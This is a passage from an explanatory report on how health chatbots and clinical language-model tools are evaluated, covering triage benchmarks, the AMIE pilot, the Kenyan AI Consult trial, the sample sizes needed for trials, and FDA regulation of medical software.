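The researchers required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, base its answer only on the message and ask no questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues tested whether these rules affected the result. They gave one variant of each of the 60 vignettes to six newer general-purpose models: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also converted all the free-text answers into letters. The table shows the results for the same four emergency vignettes.

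| Question | Answer | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | One letter with an explanation | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the rules | Free text | 35.4% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 50.0% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter only | 20.8% |

The under-triage rate therefore tripled even though the facts of the cases stayed the same. In the patient-style version, every free-text answer that counted as under-triage included advice to see someone soon, usually the same day. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the usual advice was to check glucose and ketones immediately and go to an emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them. A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered this advice appropriate. The physician also disagreed that the asthma patient without test results clearly needed an emergency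 department, but Ramaswamy and colleagues say no experienced clinician would delay care in such cases.

I think Fraile Navarro and colleagues are right that we can learn little about chatbots in general from the 52% figure. But their result is only partly reassuring. In about 60% of all the patient-style free-text answers, whether to go to hospital depended on something the patient had to check or report. Such advice may be medically sound, but it leaves the final decision to the patient, and the Oxford participants often failed to use good information when they had it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues also tested models through a programming interface rather than ChatGPT Health itself, and only one physician reviewed the answers.

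Both sides agree that a single message is a poor imitation of a consultation. Ramaswamy and colleagues expect real users to do worse because they leave out symptoms. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that a chatbot can ask about what is missing, but neither study tested this.

### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models do better on tests that don't involve human users, but they still miss emergencies. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three of them on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk cases, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8%, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. With so few cases, ChatGPT-5.5's true rate could be about 3% to 19%. The cases differ from Ramaswamy and colleagues' asthma vignettes, so the lower rates don't measure progress since January.

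A much larger study, *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a chatbot can get more information out of its users. It recruited 13,917 people with real symptoms through Google's Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026 and randomly assigned each person to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini. One followed the user's lead, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four interviewed the user before giving a final list of diagnoses.

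The interviewing chatbots were about 28% more accurate on average, with an answer counted as correct if its first five diagnoses included the right one. Chatbots given a set list of medical questions were not significantly more accurate than those that chose their own. This suggests that asking questions matters more than following an exact list.

The chatbots' lists were also more accurate than those of clinicians who read the same conversations, although the clinicians couldn't ask questions of their own. The researchers judged accuracy against diagnoses that 1,228 participants, fewer than a tenth of the total, said they had received from a clinician. Some reported their diagnosis at the start, so they may already have known the answer when they described their symptoms.

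SymptomAI is therefore a promising way to reduce the first loss in the Oxford study, the symptoms people leave out. It doesn't address the second, because the researchers measured what was on the chatbot's list, not what people concluded from it or did next. None of these newer studies used a current chatbot to repeat the Oxford comparison with people using a search engine. The gap between how well the model does alone and how well people do with it has probably narrowed, but nobody has measured by how much.

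Tests with simulated patients can't establish how well real patients would do using a chatbot on their own. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) sensibly assesses a triage tool's questions and its advice to the patient as well as its urgency rating, but it uses GPT-5.2 to simulate the patient. GPT-5.2 may do this better than GPT-4o did for the Oxford team, though only a comparison with real people would show whether it does.

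### Is a chatbot better than a search or waiting?

Supporters of health chatbots often point to people who can't see a doctor in time, and such people are a substantial minority of users. In KFF's March 2026 poll, 19% of people who used AI for health information said the cost of care was a major reason, and 18% said the same of having no regular provider. HealthDay's *One in Four Use AI for Health Information* (2026) reports that 14% of recent users in the late-2025 survey couldn't pay for a visit and 27% didn't want to pay for one.

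Patients who use a chatbot on their own would often otherwise search the web, as most of the Oxford control group did. On that evidence, the 2024 chatbots did not help people decide where to get care. However, the control group had the NHS website, and people elsewhere may have nothing as good. AI-written summaries were also uncommon in search results during the study, so a control group today might read a language model's answer without opening a chatbot. The study also had no group that simply waited.

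The ChatGPT Health results raise another problem for the access argument. Someone who can't afford a doctor benefits most from a chatbot that correctly identifies when a visit is unnecessary. People at home rarely have blood results, and without them ChatGPT Health over-triaged 95.3% of the cases that needed only monitoring at home. When it over-triaged these cases, it usually advised booking an ordinary appointment and never advised going to an emergency department. An unnecessary appointment is a minor inconvenience for someone with free care, but it could cost an uninsured person a lot of money.

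People without regular care may also be less likely to discover a mistake. NORC's *One Year Later, Use of AI for Health Information Jumps* reports that they trust AI health information slightly more than others do.

There is very little evidence about what happens to users afterwards. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found only four studies of tools that patients use before contacting a clinic. All four tested older rule-based systems, and only one used later visits as its reference standard. *Demographics, Clinical Content, Use Patterns, and Care-Seeking Intent* covers 116,890 sessions on a public symptom checker, some of them with a language model. But it recorded only what users said they intended to do, so it can't show who delayed necessary care or made a needless visit.

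The case of the man with leukaemia whose chatbot supported his false belief shows that serious harm can happen, but one case can't show how often. The Oxford study found no significant overall shift towards more urgent care among people who used chatbots. That is mildly reassuring for crowded emergency departments, but it also gives no sign that chatbots corrected people's tendency to underestimate urgency.

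### What a developer would have to show

A developer can start with scripted conversations, which Fraile Navarro and colleagues consider the most important missing experiment. Doctors write the patient's answers in advance, including some findings that the patient mentions only if the chatbot asks. In a script about a brain bleed, the patient's first message might be just "bad headache, tired". The developer can then count how often the chatbot asks whether the headache came on suddenly, and score its final advice instead of its first reply.

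Researchers should next repeat the Oxford experiment with the actual product and compare it with a current search engine. Participants should include people who have little education, aren't fluent in the chatbot's language or don't have a regular doctor. After each conversation, the researchers should ask participants what the chatbot advised and what they would do. If people misunderstand the advice, the developer can make it clearer. If they understand it but don't follow it, the developer needs to find out why.

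Such a study doesn't have to be very large. Suppose that people with a search engine choose emergency care in 60% of emergency scenarios, and the developer hopes to raise this to 70%. The study would need about 350 responses to emergency scenarios in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. Bean and colleagues collected 600 responses per group, though not all were for emergencies. The study would also need milder cases, to measure needless visits.

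People with real symptoms are a harder test. In *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, Ranji calls real-world triage the "litmus test" for these products and thinks clinicians still do better at it. An early study can have clinicians supervise the conversations, as they did when patients used Google's AMIE. A later one would have to let people use the chatbot alone, with a way to quickly reach anyone who appears to be in danger.

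If 3% of users have an emergency, detecting the same improvement would take about 23,500 people in total. That is a lot, but Google has already recruited nearly 14,000 for SymptomAI. The researchers would need to use telephone calls and medical records to follow up everyone, including people who stopped replying to the chatbot. They could then count emergencies among people who stayed at home and needless visits among those who sought care. They should judge whether the chatbot helped by what people did, though a record of its advice would help explain the errors.

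Some health chatbots need less evidence than this. The AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* lists lower-risk uses, such as translating medical jargon and preparing questions for an appointment, which a company could offer without claiming to diagnose anyone. But the list also includes brainstorming possible causes of symptoms, and a user with chest pain may treat the first suggestion as a diagnosis. Even a company that offers only the lower-risk uses should therefore test how its chatbot responds when someone describes an emergency.

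## Trials in real care, from supervised pilots to patient outcomes

Most of the tests described so far used written cases, actors or volunteers imagining their symptoms, so a wrong answer could not hurt anyone. A tool that advises on real patients can harm them, so researchers usually introduce it in stages, each exposing more people to its mistakes. Few language models have reached the last stage. Chen and colleagues found only 19 randomised trials with real patient data.

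### What each stage has to show

After tests on stored records, the tool usually goes into shadow deployment, where it runs during real care but its output is hidden from the people giving that care. This shows how the tool performs on records that are still incomplete and how many alarms it would raise. During one such deployment, researchers in London noticed that Google's mammography classifier needed a new threshold.

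A hospital should move on only if the error rates on its own patients stay within the limits it set beforehand. It also needs a plan for cases where the hidden output seems right and the doctor seems wrong. If the tool flags a possible brain bleed in someone the emergency department is about to send home, withholding the warning to protect the study would be indefensible. A doctor from outside the treating team could check the hidden alarms as they come in and alert the team when necessary.

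A chatbot that interviews patients can't be properly tested at this stage, because it is hidden from patients and can't ask them questions. It can read transcripts of nurses' interviews, but that doesn't test the questions it would ask. Its developers therefore have to go straight from simulated patients to a supervised pilot.

In a supervised pilot, a few clinicians or patients see the output while a supervisor watches and can intervene. The pilot should show that people use the tool as intended and that supervisors seldom have to correct it. It can also reveal problems that records don't capture. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes one such problem at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. Penda first planned to have its software check each visit when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy.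 By then, the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to change it.

A randomised trial then compares patients whose care involves the tool with patients whose care doesn't. Each stage has at least one reporting standard, a checklist of what researchers should disclose when they publish.

| Stage | Who sees the output | What it should show | Reporting standard |
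|---|---|---|---|
| Stored cases and records | Researchers | Acceptable error rates | TRIPOD-LLM, STARD-AI |
| Shadow deployment | Researchers | Acceptable error rates on live, incomplete records | STARD-AI |
| Supervised pilot | A few clinicians or patients | People use the tool safely and supervisors seldom step in | DECIDE-AI |
| Randomised trial | One of the groups | Patients do better, or no worse than an agreed margin | CONSORT-AI |

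TRIPOD-LLM applies to studies of language models in general, so researchers can also use it at the later stages. STARD-AI is for studies of diagnostic accuracy, DECIDE-AI for the first use of a tool in live care, and CONSORT-AI for randomised trials. None of these reporting guidelines sets a pass mark, so a paper can satisfy every item and still describe a useless tool. Deciding how much evidence is enough is partly up to regulators, and the next section covers the US Food and Drug Administration's ladder of clinical confirmation.

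### AMIE at a Boston clinic

AMIE is Google's chatbot for medical interviews. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) presents a pilot with real patients as the next step after Google's tests with actors. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports the pilot in full. Between April and November 2025, patients chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment at a large primary care practice in Boston. AMIE asked about their symptoms and then listed possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor, who received the transcript and a summary.

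A physician watched every chat live through screen sharing and could stop it if someone was at risk of harm, the chat distressed the patient, AMIE's advice might be dangerous, or the patient asked to stop. Afterwards, the physician spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes. The researchers began with ten patients, then paused recruitment to check that this supervision worked.

No supervisor had to stop any of the 100 completed chats. Two of the patients missed their appointments. For the other 98, three physicians who had not seen AMIE's list of up to seven possible diagnoses determined the final diagnosis from the patient's records eight weeks later. That diagnosis was first on AMIE's list for 56% of patients, in the top three for 75% and anywhere on the list for 90%.

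For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the reference standard for these figures was the judgement of a clinician who may have read AMIE's list. AMIE's accuracy was somewhat higher for these patients than for those with a confirming test, perhaps because the list influenced the doctors or because these cases were easier.

The study also left out many of the patients who would have been hardest for AMIE. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health problems, people whose main language wasn't English and anyone without a laptop or desktop computer. The 100 patients accounted for about 7% of the 1,452 urgent visits booked during the study, and they were younger than the clinic's usual patients. AMIE never had to send anyone to an emergency department, so its ability to recognise an emergency in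 a real patient remains untested.

The study had no control group either. Doctors who had read the transcript found it helpful in 33 of 44 visits, and in more than half they thought it might have changed what they did, but nobody knows whether any changes were for the better. Reviewers who didn't know which lists and plans were AMIE's and which were the doctors' saw no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses, but considered the doctors' plans more practical and cost-effective. The doctors had examined the patients and could read both their records and AMIE's transcript, so this was not a test of AMIE against ordinary care.

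*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026. It had no comparison group, so it cannot support the title of Google's announcement, Schaekermann's *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (2026). The study's evidence about relationships came from surveys and interviews with people who had all used AMIE or its transcripts.

Two news reports, Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* and Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), give the figures from the *Lancet* version, which mostly match those in the preprint.

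| | Preprint | *Lancet* version |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 completed the chat, 98 of whom also saw a doctor | 98 completed both |
| Safety stops | 0 | 0 |
| Final diagnosis in the top three | 75% | 75% |
| Chats in which supervisors added or corrected something | 3 | Up to 6 |
| Rated "somewhat harmful" by the patient's doctor | 1 | 1 |

The rise in interventions matters more than the change from 100 patients to 98, which only reflects a different way of counting. In the preprint, supervisors intervened three times: to ask about symptoms to rule out an emergency, to explain when to seek emergency care, and to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still in the future. The *Lancet* version reports five chats in which supervisors added clinical information and one with an invented statement, though it may define interventions more broadly. The chat rated somewhat harmful had made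 the patient anxious by listing cancer as a possibility.

### What no events in 100 can rule out

Zero safety stops is a good result, but it doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If each chat has a probability p of needing a stop, the probability of seeing none in n chats is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit for p is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n

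If 100 chats pass without a stop, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. At that rate, supervisors would have had to step in more than 40 times if AMIE had interviewed all 1,452 urgent patients. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 chats without a stop, and ruling out one above 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000.

Even these limits apply only to patients like those in the study, and only if supervisors noticed every danger. The corrections matter more to a clinic that wants to use AMIE without live supervision, since nobody would be there to make them. The correction rate was six in 98, or about 6%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 13%. Some of the corrections were minor, but one supervisor thought it necessary to rule out an emergency.

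The researchers accept this limit, writing in the *Lancet* version that the evidence "does not yet support autonomous use for diagnosis, triage, or management". Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that larger independent studies should compare such tools with current care. Such a study could randomise patients between AMIE and the clinic's usual intake, and have a physician read each transcript soon after the chat instead of watching it live.

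### AI Consult in Kenya

Penda's software, AI Consult, is further along in these stages than AMIE. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and see patients on their own. When a clinical officer finishes a section of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis, a language model checks the notes so far. It returns green for no concern, yellow for advice that the clinician may open, or red for a warning that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing.

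An earlier version from February 2024 ran only when clinicians asked for it, which they did in about 60% of visits. Penda's own staff checked 100 random cases and found no harmful advice in the 99 they could rate, which is again consistent with a true rate of 3%. In a larger check, physicians reviewed 1,469 records from the summer of 2024 (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*).

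In 2025, Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians at 15 clinics. About half of the clinicians had the new automatic version of the software. The researchers call this a quality improvement study, which can sound observational, but a 2026 conference abstract with the same title, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describes the clinicians as block-randomised, so the comparison was probably fairer than the label suggests. Many of the researchers worked for Penda or for OpenAI, whose GPT-4o the software used.

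Independent physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with AI Consult. That is one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits, which implies that about a third of visits without the tool contained such an error. In follow-up calls, however, only 4.3% of patients treated without the tool and 3.8% of those treated with it said they were not feeling better, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of the errors the physicians found evidently did not stop patients from recovering.

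### The randomised trial

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) then tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. Between April and July 2025, they randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics, 52 to use the software and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients. They randomised clinicians instead of patients because a clinician who learns something from the software will remember it with the next patient. The earlier study gave reason to expect this, since the share of visits that began with a red warning fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians who had the tool.

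The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Treatment counted as failed if the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or had a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis or death. Interviewers who didn't know which group patients were in phoned them on days 3 and 14, and pairs of family physicians judged every event that patients reported.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI Consult group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77). The plausible range for the odds ratio was 0.55 to 1.08, which includes 1, the value for no effect.

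Clinicians with AI Consult wrote better notes. Six family physicians rated 2,000 visits, and clinicians with the tool had 1.74 times the odds of a better rating for their diagnosis (plausible range 1.28 to 2.36). The software cost about four US cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics was 15 cents per patient lower with it. The researchers looked for this saving only after the trial, and it leaves out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

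University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* describes the tool as safe. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the software. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that the trial was too small to detect rare harms, and that finding no difference does not prove equal safety. Unlike the researchers in the Swedish mammography trial, they also hadn't set a non-inferiority margin (the largest acceptable worsening) in advance. The Kenyan result for treatment failure would have met the Swedish margin of 20%, but choosing a margin after seeing the result proves little.

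The trial also shows how small audits can mislead. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red warnings and considered 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, including 11 that were clearly so. Penda's audit had found nothing harmful in 99 outputs. The two checks used different versions of the software and different kinds of output, but finding no harm in a sample of 99 is not strong evidence against a rate of 1% or 2%.

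### Why the crude and adjusted results point in opposite directions

The raw count shows slightly more failures with AI Consult, an odds ratio of 1.08, while the adjusted result favours it. This can happen without any mistake in the analysis. Suppose a tool reduces failures at two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it attend the clinic where failures are more common:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
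|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with milder cases | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 98 of 4,000 (2.45%) | 70 of 4,000 (1.75%) |

The tool helps at both clinics but looks harmful when their results are combined, a reversal known as Simpson's paradox. Comparing patients within each clinic gives the right answer.

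The Kenyan trial had this kind of imbalance. Randomisation gave each group nearly the same number of clinicians but did not spread their patients evenly over the clinics. Clinicians with AI Consult treated 1,088 of the 1,489 patients at Zimmerman, the largest clinic, but only 90 of the 675 at Pipeline. If failures were more common at clinics where these clinicians treated most of the patients, the raw comparison would make the tool look worse than it was. Differences between individual clinicians could have had the same effect.

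The adjusted result is therefore the better estimate, but still uncertain. The whole trial had 196 failures, fewer than two per clinician, so a few unusual clinicians could have noticeably shifted the result. The adjusted estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

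Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. Slightly more patients in the AI Consult group got worse, though a reader could easily conclude from this figure that fewer did. The safest summary is that the trial found no clear difference, since its result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

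### Why better notes did not become better outcomes

Some of the improvement may have been only in the notes. AI Consult lets clinicians copy its suggestions into the record, which makes a note look more thorough even if the consultation was the same. The physicians who rated the notes could not see the consultations themselves.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The physicians considered 92% of the red warnings mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 19.5% completely and another 57.3% in part. The physicians judged the clinician's choice unjustified in 716 of the 1,000 cases. The Kenyan clinicians were treating real patients, unlike the kidney specialists, who similarly left more than half of their correctable errors uncorrected.

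Treatment changed too little to make much difference to patients' health. Among patients with a high fever, 76% received antibiotics with AI Consult and 79% without it. New diagnoses of high blood pressure were about equally common in both groups. Clinicians tested only 5% to 6% of the patients they had identified as at risk of diabetes, whether or not they had AI Consult, so most of these patients couldn't benefit from having their risk correctly noted.

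Most patients in primary care would recover even if their care did not improve. About 60% of those in the trial had a fever or an infection, and many such illnesses clear up on their own. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, makes this point in the University of Birmingham announcement and adds that changes in outcomes from better care are very difficult to measure.

The outcome measure could also miss benefits. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. She thought he had a cold until AI Consult advised her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Without the tool, the boy might have gone home, recovered from his cold and counted as a successful treatment on day 14. We can't tell from one case how often this happens, but we would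 be more likely to find out from a trial that followed patients for a year.

Finally, Penda's care was already unusually good. According to Korom and colleagues, an earlier system of fixed reminders and other quality measures had raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to more than 90%. AI Consult might improve care more at a clinic with lower standards, although such a clinic may also lack the electronic records and training the software needs.

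### How many patients a trial needs

Other randomised trials of language models in real care have appeared in 2026, but they offer little evidence on whether patients get healthier. Agweyu and colleagues cite two. One tested a primary care chatbot designed with the local community. The other, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is the trial in which reading a chatbot's report barely changed doctors' notes. Its chatbot interviewed patients before they saw a specialist, and Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues note that such interviews have made consultations more efficient and made care seem better coordinated. These improvements are useful but much easier to detect than a change in health.

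The difficulty is mostly one of numbers. Suppose researchers hope to reduce treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, which would be a valuable result for a tool that costs four cents. The number of patients needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two failure rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. With p₁ = 0.020 and p₂ = 0.015, n is about 10,800 patients per group.

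That would be enough if the trial randomised each patient separately. When it randomises clinicians, researchers have to allow for the similar outcomes of each clinician's patients. They multiply n by a correction called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the correlation between the outcomes of one clinician's patients. The Kenyan trial had about 91 patients per clinician. Even if ρ is only 0.01, the design effect is 1.9 and the trial needs about 20,500 patients per group, or about 41,000 patients and 450 clinicians in total.

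Running the Kenyan trial for longer would not have solved this, because the trial needed at least n × ρ clinicians per group, which here is 108, however many patients each clinician saw. Agweyu and colleagues had about half that many. Penda sees more than 1,000 patients a day, so the number of patients was not the main constraint. A larger trial would have to recruit clinicians from other organisations.

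The researchers had planned their trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for software that comments on notes. Assuming a design effect of 1.5, the target of 9,000 patients was ample for detecting a fall that large, but it left little chance of detecting a smaller benefit.

Trials would need to be even larger to detect differences in serious outcomes. About 0.4% of the control group died or went into hospital. Detecting a one-quarter reduction in that rate would take roughly 59,000 patients per group, even before the correction for clinicians. The researchers' estimates are similar. The University of Birmingham announcement mentions more than 100,000 patients, and Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 to detect a meaningful difference.

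Trials of this size are possible, since the Swedish mammography trial was nearly as large. But in that trial, researchers could assign each woman separately and find later cancers through routine follow-up. Individual assignment and follow-up are both harder when testing a language model that changes how clinicians think.

A trial could be smaller, and therefore cheaper, if it enrolled patients who are more likely to be harmed by a wrong diagnosis. If treatment failed for 10% of patients instead of 2%, detecting the same relative improvement, to 7.5%, would take about 2,000 patients per group before accounting for the design effect. Emergency patients with chest pain or a sudden headache might be suitable. A positive result would apply only to them, but they are also the patients who could benefit most from a better diagnosis.

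### Do trials finish too late?

Critics of such trials object that a model is out of date before its trial ends. The Kenyan trial enrolled its last patients in July 2025, using a version of GPT-4o from that May. The results appeared on 26 June 2026, according to NIHR Birmingham Biomedical Research Centre's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). By then, OpenAI had released GPT-5 and several successors. In the AMIE study, the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash after 50 chats because of delays on their research computers. They expected little loss of quality, but the 90% figure combines the results of both models.

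Some of this delay is avoidable. Recruitment in Kenya took only 12 weeks. The journal received the paper five months later and published it online six months after that. Researchers could save about half a year by posting their results when they submit them, as many already do.

A platform trial can save more time. It keeps one protocol, one set of clinics and one follow-up system running, adding new versions of the tool as they appear and dropping others. Researchers used this design to test a series of COVID-19 treatments in Britain's RECOVERY trial. Versions tested at the same time can share a control group, so comparing three of them with usual care takes four groups instead of six. But each version still needs its own 20,500 patients. If the developer replaces the model every few months, the trial may never enroll that many patients for any one version.

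Researchers can instead test the whole workflow, including the alerts, the clinicians and whichever model is current. AI Consult suits this because Penda can swap the model without rebuilding the rest. The trial would show whether patients do better at clinics that use the tool and keep it up to date, which is what a clinic manager needs to know. But good results from one version could hide harm from another, so researchers would have to record which model advised on each patient and check each model separately for signs of harm.

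Between trials, a clinic can re-test each new version on a fixed set of past cases, then in shadow deployment, and compare its errors with those of the version tested in the trial. This takes days or weeks instead of years. Good reporting makes re-testing easier. For example, Agweyu and colleagues followed CONSORT-AI and published their full instructions to the model, so others can give the same instructions to a newer one. Re-testing can show that a new model makes fewer mistakes, but not that clinicians will respond to its advice in the same way, so the tool still needs a new trial if its users or purpose change.

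Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a "temporal benchmark" and expect newer models to do better, so nobody should use their trial to estimate how often a current model is wrong. GPT-4o's age is a weaker reason to ignore the trial altogether. A better model would probably notice problems that GPT-4o missed, and might give fewer unsafe warnings. But it would still be advising clinicians who follow a fifth of its warnings completely, in clinics where few people at risk of diabetes get a test. The claim that a newer model would have reduced treatment failure is a prediction that needs its own trial.

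## What the US Food and Drug Administration expects

A company that wants to sell a diagnostic tool in the United States may first need the FDA's permission. This depends mainly on what the tool is for and who uses it, so two products built on the same language model can face different requirements.

### When software is a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, and software can qualify without any hardware. The FDA judges intent from advertising and design as well as from the maker's formal statements, so a product with a disclaimer can still be a medical device.

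In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. The FDA explains how it interprets this exemption in its guidance on clinical decision support, which it revised in January 2026. To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns such as heart tracings.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's notes or a treatment guideline.
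3. It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
4. The professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation and so doesn't have to rely mainly on the software.

A general chatbot usually avoids FDA review because of its stated purpose. OpenAI, for example, says that ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. If the company advertised it as a way to find out what is wrong with you, it would probably be a device, and it would fail the third criterion because its advice goes to patients. This distinction is awkward because a quarter of American adults already use chatbots to look for the cause of their symptoms. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), advises companies that believe their patient apps are exempt to reconsider.

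A reference tool for clinicians has a better claim to the exemption. One that reads a doctor's typed notes and returns several possible diagnoses, with the findings for and against each and links to guidelines, probably meets all four criteria. It would fail the first if it also interpreted photographs of rashes. It could fail the fourth if doctors used it in emergencies, because they might not have time to check its reasons.

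The January 2026 revision made the exemption easier to use. The FDA previously expected such software to offer more than one option. It now says it will not enforce device requirements against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Under this approach, called enforcement discretion, makers don't have to apply for review of their products or register them, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center (2025), a Washington think tank.

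A diagnostic product that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion however well it explains itself, and the FDA regulates it as a device.

The fourth criterion, that doctors can check the advice, is the weakest part of the exemption. In the Spanish simulation described earlier, doctors repeated more than half of the tool's wrong suggestions. An exempt tool can mislead doctors in the same way, and the FDA will not have reviewed its error rate.

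### The routes to market

The FDA sorts devices into three classes by risk. A device's class and whether a similar device already exists determine how a company gets permission to sell it.

| Route | For which devices | What the company must show |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) | Mostly Class II (moderate risk) | The device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market, called the predicate |
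| De Novo | New types of device with low or moderate risk | General and special safety rules are enough to control the risks |
| Premarket approval | Class III (high risk) | Evidence, usually from clinical studies, that the device is safe and effective |

IDx-DR, the retinal software tested in primary care clinics, went through the De Novo route in 2018 because no comparable device existed. Later programs for the same task could then use the 510(k) route, with IDx-DR as a possible predicate. Most AI devices are in Class II, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. More than 96% have been cleared through 510(k), according to an American Hospital Association figure reported by 24x7, a magazine for hospital equipment managers.

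A 510(k) clearance is therefore weaker evidence than it may sound. It means the FDA accepted a comparison with an older device, and the company may never have shown that patients do better. The hospital association complains instead that the route limits how many uses a company can seek permission for at once. That limit suits an image classifier but not a language model that can comment on a thousand diseases.

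### UpDoc, a cleared device that talks

On December 23, 2025, the FDA cleared UpDoc, a product that helps people with diabetes adjust their insulin, through the 510(k) route. The clearance became widely known only when the company announced it in June 2026. A language model talks with the patient, but the dose comes from fixed instructions set by a physician, a design that Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes as a deterministic protocol with a conversational interface. Innolitics is a consultancy that helps companies get devices cleared, so it has an interest in how the FDA treats them.

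This design prevents the most dangerous kind of error, because the model can't make up a dose. It could still do harm by recording a blood sugar of 180 as 118, or by missing symptoms of low blood sugar that a patient describes. But developers can test for these errors much more easily than for errors in open-ended medical advice. Insulin calculators that follow a prescriber's instructions were already on the market, which probably explains why UpDoc could use the 510(k) route.

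UpDoc's clearance shows that at least one FDA-regulated device uses generative AI, but some press reports in 2026 still stated that none did. The six months between the clearance and its announcement may explain the mistake. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, was more careful in August, reporting that most of the more than 1,000 AI devices the FDA has authorised don't use generative AI. Which devices count also depends on the definition. Eglovitch quotes the FDA's definition, which covers any model that imitates its input data to generate "derived synthetic content", including images. Software that creates an artificial CT scan from an MRI scan might count, and the FDA cleared programs of that kind years ago.

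UpDoc does not diagnose patients. It is the only cleared language-model product that Innolitics cites in its August review, which mentions no clearance for diagnosis. New clearances can take months to attract attention, as UpDoc's did. A hospital offered an "FDA-cleared" diagnostic chatbot should therefore ask for the clearance number and read the intended use in the FDA's public database. A company might have clearance for one narrow function and advertise the whole product as cleared.

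UpDoc's design could work for some diagnostic tasks. In a headache app, a language model could ask questions and record the answers, while a fixed rule sent anyone with a sudden, severe headache or a stiff neck to an emergency department. Doctors could inspect the rule, and the developer could measure how often the model recorded a symptom wrongly. The design wouldn't work for a tool meant to recognise whatever disease a patient has, because nobody could write all the rules.

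### A discussion paper, not a rulebook

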